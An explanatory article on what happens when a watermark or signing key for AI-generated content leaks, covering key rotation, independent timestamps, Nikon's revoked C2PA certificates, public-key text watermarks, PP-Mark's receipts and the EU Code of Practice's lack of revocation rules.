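Suppose a provider has marked all its texts with one key for two years and then learns that the key has leaked. Marking the texts again would mean changing their words, and the provider couldn't replace every copy, since the texts are on websites and in other people's files, so for these texts it can change only the detector.

| What the detector does with the old key | Genuine old texts | Forgeries made with the old key |
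|---|---|---|
| Accepts it as before | Pass | Pass |
| Ignores it | Fail | Fail |
| Reports a match with a warning | Get a warning | Get a warning |

The last two columns are identical because a thief who has the key can produce the same pattern as the provider. No detector setting can separate the thief's text from the provider's by the watermark alone.

Changing keys regularly limits the damage from a leak. If the provider had used a new key every month, one leaked key would cast doubt on about 4 per cent of the texts from those two years. The keys would have to be independent, unlike those in a one-way chain, and the detector would have to check each text against all 24, using a slightly higher threshold.

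### Dates from an independent source

A text that someone verifiably saved before the theft can't be the thief's work. Designers of digital signatures use dates in this way to keep old documents valid after a leak. *SealClub* (2022) describes a system for printed documents that carry a signature in a QR code. When an issuer's private key leaks, a public revocation list records the key and when it was revoked. A separate time-stamping service has already signed each document's signature together with the time, so readers can still trust documents from before the leak. This protection fails if the time-stamping service's key leaks too.

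The date has to come from someone other than the key's owner, because a thief can write any date into a forgery. *Notarized Agents* (2026), a proposal for signed receipts that record what AI agents have done, uses the time a public log received each receipt. The checker rejects any receipt that the log received at or after the revocation time, while earlier receipts remain valid.

A forgery that enters the log between the theft and the revocation still passes unless the owner backdates the revocation to before the theft, which requires knowing when the theft happened. When the official US inquiry reported in 2024, Microsoft still couldn't determine when its consumer signing key had been stolen.

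A typical text watermark contains no date, so the provider needs a separate record. *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance* (2026) combines an image watermark with a registry of the versions an issuer has released. If someone presents an old version, the checker reports that a newer one has replaced it. An altered copy counts as a new version only if the issuer has authenticated its release. The design assumes that the issuer still controls the watermark key, and its forgery tests use an opponent without the key, so they don't show how well the registry would work after a leak.

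### Nikon's revoked certificates

In 2025, Nikon had to recover after one of its camera models signed false pictures. Cameras that support C2PA, an open standard for signed metadata, sign each picture with a private key and attach a certificate that lets anyone check the signature. In August 2025, Nikon announced that the Z6III would be its first camera to do this, through the Nikon Authenticity Service. The photographer Adam Horshack then found a fault in the multiple-exposure mode that let the camera sign pictures it had not taken. His camera later signed an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. Nobody is known to have stolen a key, but Nikon faced much the same problem as after a theft, because false pictures could carry valid signatures.

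Nikon confirmed the fault on September 4, eight days after releasing the feature, and suspended the service. About two weeks later it told registered users by email that it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued before the suspension. The email, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, described the credentials on their pictures as "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers lost their proof too, and a cut-off date would not have saved it because the fault had been there from the first day. The loss was limited because the service was new, whereas a watermark key may have been used to mark several years of content before it leaks.

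PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains why revoking the certificates was not enough. A camera that already had a certificate could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which removed the certificate. Checking tools also did not look for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted the false pictures. When Horshack turned this check on, his pictures failed it. He asked the developers of one tool, c2patool, to turn it on by default. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (August 2026) reported that the authenticity service was still disabled.

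A watermark provider that runs the only detector can revoke a key for everyone at once. If it distributes the detector as software, it depends, as Nikon did, on other people to update their copies.

### Checking without the power to mark

With an ordinary watermark, anyone who has the detector's key can also forge the mark. In a public-key design, the provider marks content with a private key, and anyone can check the mark with a public key that can't be used for marking. Checking then requires no secret that could leak. Leaking the private key is as serious as before, but fewer machines need to hold it.

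Anthropic uses both kinds of mark. Anyone can check the signed metadata on Claude's files with a free tool, which Anthropic calls the Claude Content Checker. The detector for Claude's text watermark, which relies on a secret key, is open only to approved organisations. (The EU's rules also allow providers to restrict text detectors because their results are less reliable.)

In 2023, Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues published a public-key watermark for text. The generator writes an opening passage and signs it with the private key, then hides the signature in the text that follows. For each bit of the signature, it draws short blocks of text from the model until a public hash function maps one to that bit. A reader can recover the bits with the same function and check the signature with the public key. Someone without the private key can't produce a valid signature for a new opening passage.

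Embedding a signature this way requires long texts and extra computation. Each block has about an even chance of giving the right bit, so the generator needs two attempts on average. If a signature has 384 bits and each block has four tokens, the signature takes up 1,536 tokens and the model has to generate about 3,000, but the EU's Code of Practice requires a watermark on any passage longer than 200 tokens. Editing is also a greater problem than for a green list, which only needs a surplus of favoured tokens. A signature fails if a single bit is wrong, and error correction can repair only a limited number of changes. A public check also lets someone who wants to remove the watermark see whether they have succeeded.

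### PP-Mark's receipts

Ko and Kim (2026), in *PP-Mark*, propose a publicly checkable watermark for images and describe what a producer should do after a leak. The system marks the random starting noise of a diffusion model:

1. The generator hashes the prompt, the model's name, the random seed and the image size. It then hashes the result with a secret key k to get a public number b, the binding value.
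2. It derives a pattern of plus and minus signs from b and shifts the starting noise accordingly.
3. It issues a receipt for the finished image. The receipt is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that something is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here it shows that the generator knew a key that fits b, and that the recorded noise follows the pattern. It applies only to an image with exactly the same pixels.
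4. A checker estimates the noise from the image, measures how well it matches the pattern, and verifies the receipt.

The checker can use the match score alone for routine screening, or require the receipt as well. Requiring the receipt makes a large difference because b is public, so anyone can work out the pattern for a particular image. In one test where the opponent had full access to each detector, PP-Mark accepted 76 per cent of the forgeries when it used the score alone and none when it also required the receipt. Each of six other image watermarks accepted all of the forgeries.

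A receipt takes an estimated 17 seconds to produce and is 2.81 megabytes in size. If someone recompresses or crops the image, as happens to many pictures that circulate online, the receipt no longer applies and the checker has only the score, which is the weaker check. The score still identified 94 per cent of marked images after strong JPEG compression.

### Numbered periods and a revocation list

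Ko and Kim recommend that a producer divide time into numbered periods, each with its own key, and state the period in each image's metadata. If a key leaks, the producer adds its period to a public revocation list, and checkers reject every receipt from that period. Receipts from all other periods stay valid, so a routine change of key doesn't affect older images.

The list also rejects genuine receipts from the revoked period, so the producer loses up to a month's or a year's receipts, depending on the length of the period. The scheme doesn't use independent dates to save images made before the theft. It also protects only people whose software checks the list, and Nikon's case shows that software may not. The recommendation covers receipts but doesn't explain what a checker should do when it has only a score.

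Ko and Kim write that anyone who obtains k can issue valid receipts in the producer's name, so their security theorem assumes that k is secret. It also assumes that the checker already knows the producer's binding value. The receipt can't establish whose binding value it is, because anyone can choose a key and compute a binding value from it. The receipt doesn't prove the period number either, so a checker has to rely on whatever protects the metadata to know that the stated period is correct.

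The theorem is also limited because the proof checks only 32 of 1,000 sampled noise values. If 125 of the 1,000 broke the pattern, the proof would miss all of them about 1.3 per cent of the time. This figure applies to a single image the opponent fixes in advance, and does not cover an opponent who tries many images.

The periods and the revocation list are operational guidance, and the main experiments all assume that the opponent doesn't have k. But Ko and Kim also tested the loss of a different key, the one that signs the metadata. They compared four ways of checking 100 images under two attacks. In the first, a thief with the signing key attached a false binding value to an image. In the second, the signer produced an image without a watermark and signed it anyway. The table gives the share of false images that passed.

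| What the checker requires | False binding value | No watermark |
|---|---|---|
| A valid signature | 100% | 100% |
| A valid signature and a matching watermark | 100% | 0% |
| PP-Mark's score | 0% | 0% |
| PP-Mark's score and receipt | 0% | 0% |

The second row shows two layers that seem separate but aren't. The checker required both a signature and a watermark, but a thief with only the signing key could pass both checks. The checker took the binding value from the signed metadata, so the thief could choose one whose pattern happened to match the image. PP-Mark blocked this because the thief couldn't compute the producer's binding values without k, but this works only if the checker can tell which values are the producer's.

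Ko and Kim acknowledge that an ordinary signature on an image's hash is simpler and sufficient if people trust the signer and only want to know whether the image has changed. PP-Mark adds evidence that the producer embedded a watermark, and a score that survives some editing.

### A signature beside a watermark

Signed metadata and a watermark can protect each other if each has its own secret and neither check relies on the other's data. A thief with only one of the keys can't forge both the signature and the watermark, so a checker that requires both would reject the thief's fakes. It would also reject many genuine pictures, because metadata is easily lost.

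Recovery is somewhat easier for the metadata than for the watermark, because a provider that still has a file can attach a new signature without changing the picture, while a new watermark would change the pixels. Copies elsewhere keep the old signature. Plain text has no signed layer to rely on.

### What the EU Code asks for

Providers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) commit to keeping the private keys for their metadata signatures confidential, except where secure handling isn't possible, for example when a model runs on a user's own device. The Code has no equivalent rule for watermark keys. Its closest commitment is to follow good cybersecurity practice in protecting a detector if uncontrolled access could weaken the watermark. Providers also have to assess how well their marks resist copying and other malicious behaviour,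 and the Code encourages them to limit the rate of queries.

The Code has no procedure for replacing or revoking a leaked key, or for warning the public about the leak. A general commitment to correct known shortcomings might cover a leak, but it includes no rule for treating content marked with the old key.

The Code may make recovery harder, because a provider that retires a detector must replace it with one that is at least as good and can still detect previously marked content. The Code makes no exception for content marked with a leaked key, but it is unclear whether dropping a single key counts as retiring a detector. A provider that kept testing for the old key and reported matches with a warning would probably run less risk of breaking the rule than one that ignored the key.

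Another rule requires providers to supply, on request, a signed detection result with a timestamp and a hash of the content, which could help some users after a leak. If a newspaper had a text checked in March and the key leaked in June, the newspaper could show that the text already carried the mark in March. This helps only users who requested a result, and only if the key had not already leaked when the text was checked.

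Providers may also keep logs or fingerprints of their output, which could help them recognise genuine old content without relying on the leaked key. The Code makes these optional and requires limited retention periods, so a provider may have deleted the records by the time it discovers a leak.

Other rules affect who holds the keys. A provider that shuts down its detector without a replacement must give it to the authorities, under confidentiality safeguards. With an ordinary watermark, this gives the authorities a key that can also forge the mark. By February 2, 2027, providers must make their detectors work together. They can forward each query to the right provider's detector, which lets every company keep its own key. They can also share one detection service, but that service may hold several companies' keys, so a single break-in could expose them all.

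Anthropic has signed the Code, but neither its announcement of Claude's watermark nor its support page includes a policy on replacing a leaked key. Google's May 2026 announcement and its SynthID product page don't include one either. The European Commission says its AI Office will review the Code at least every two years.
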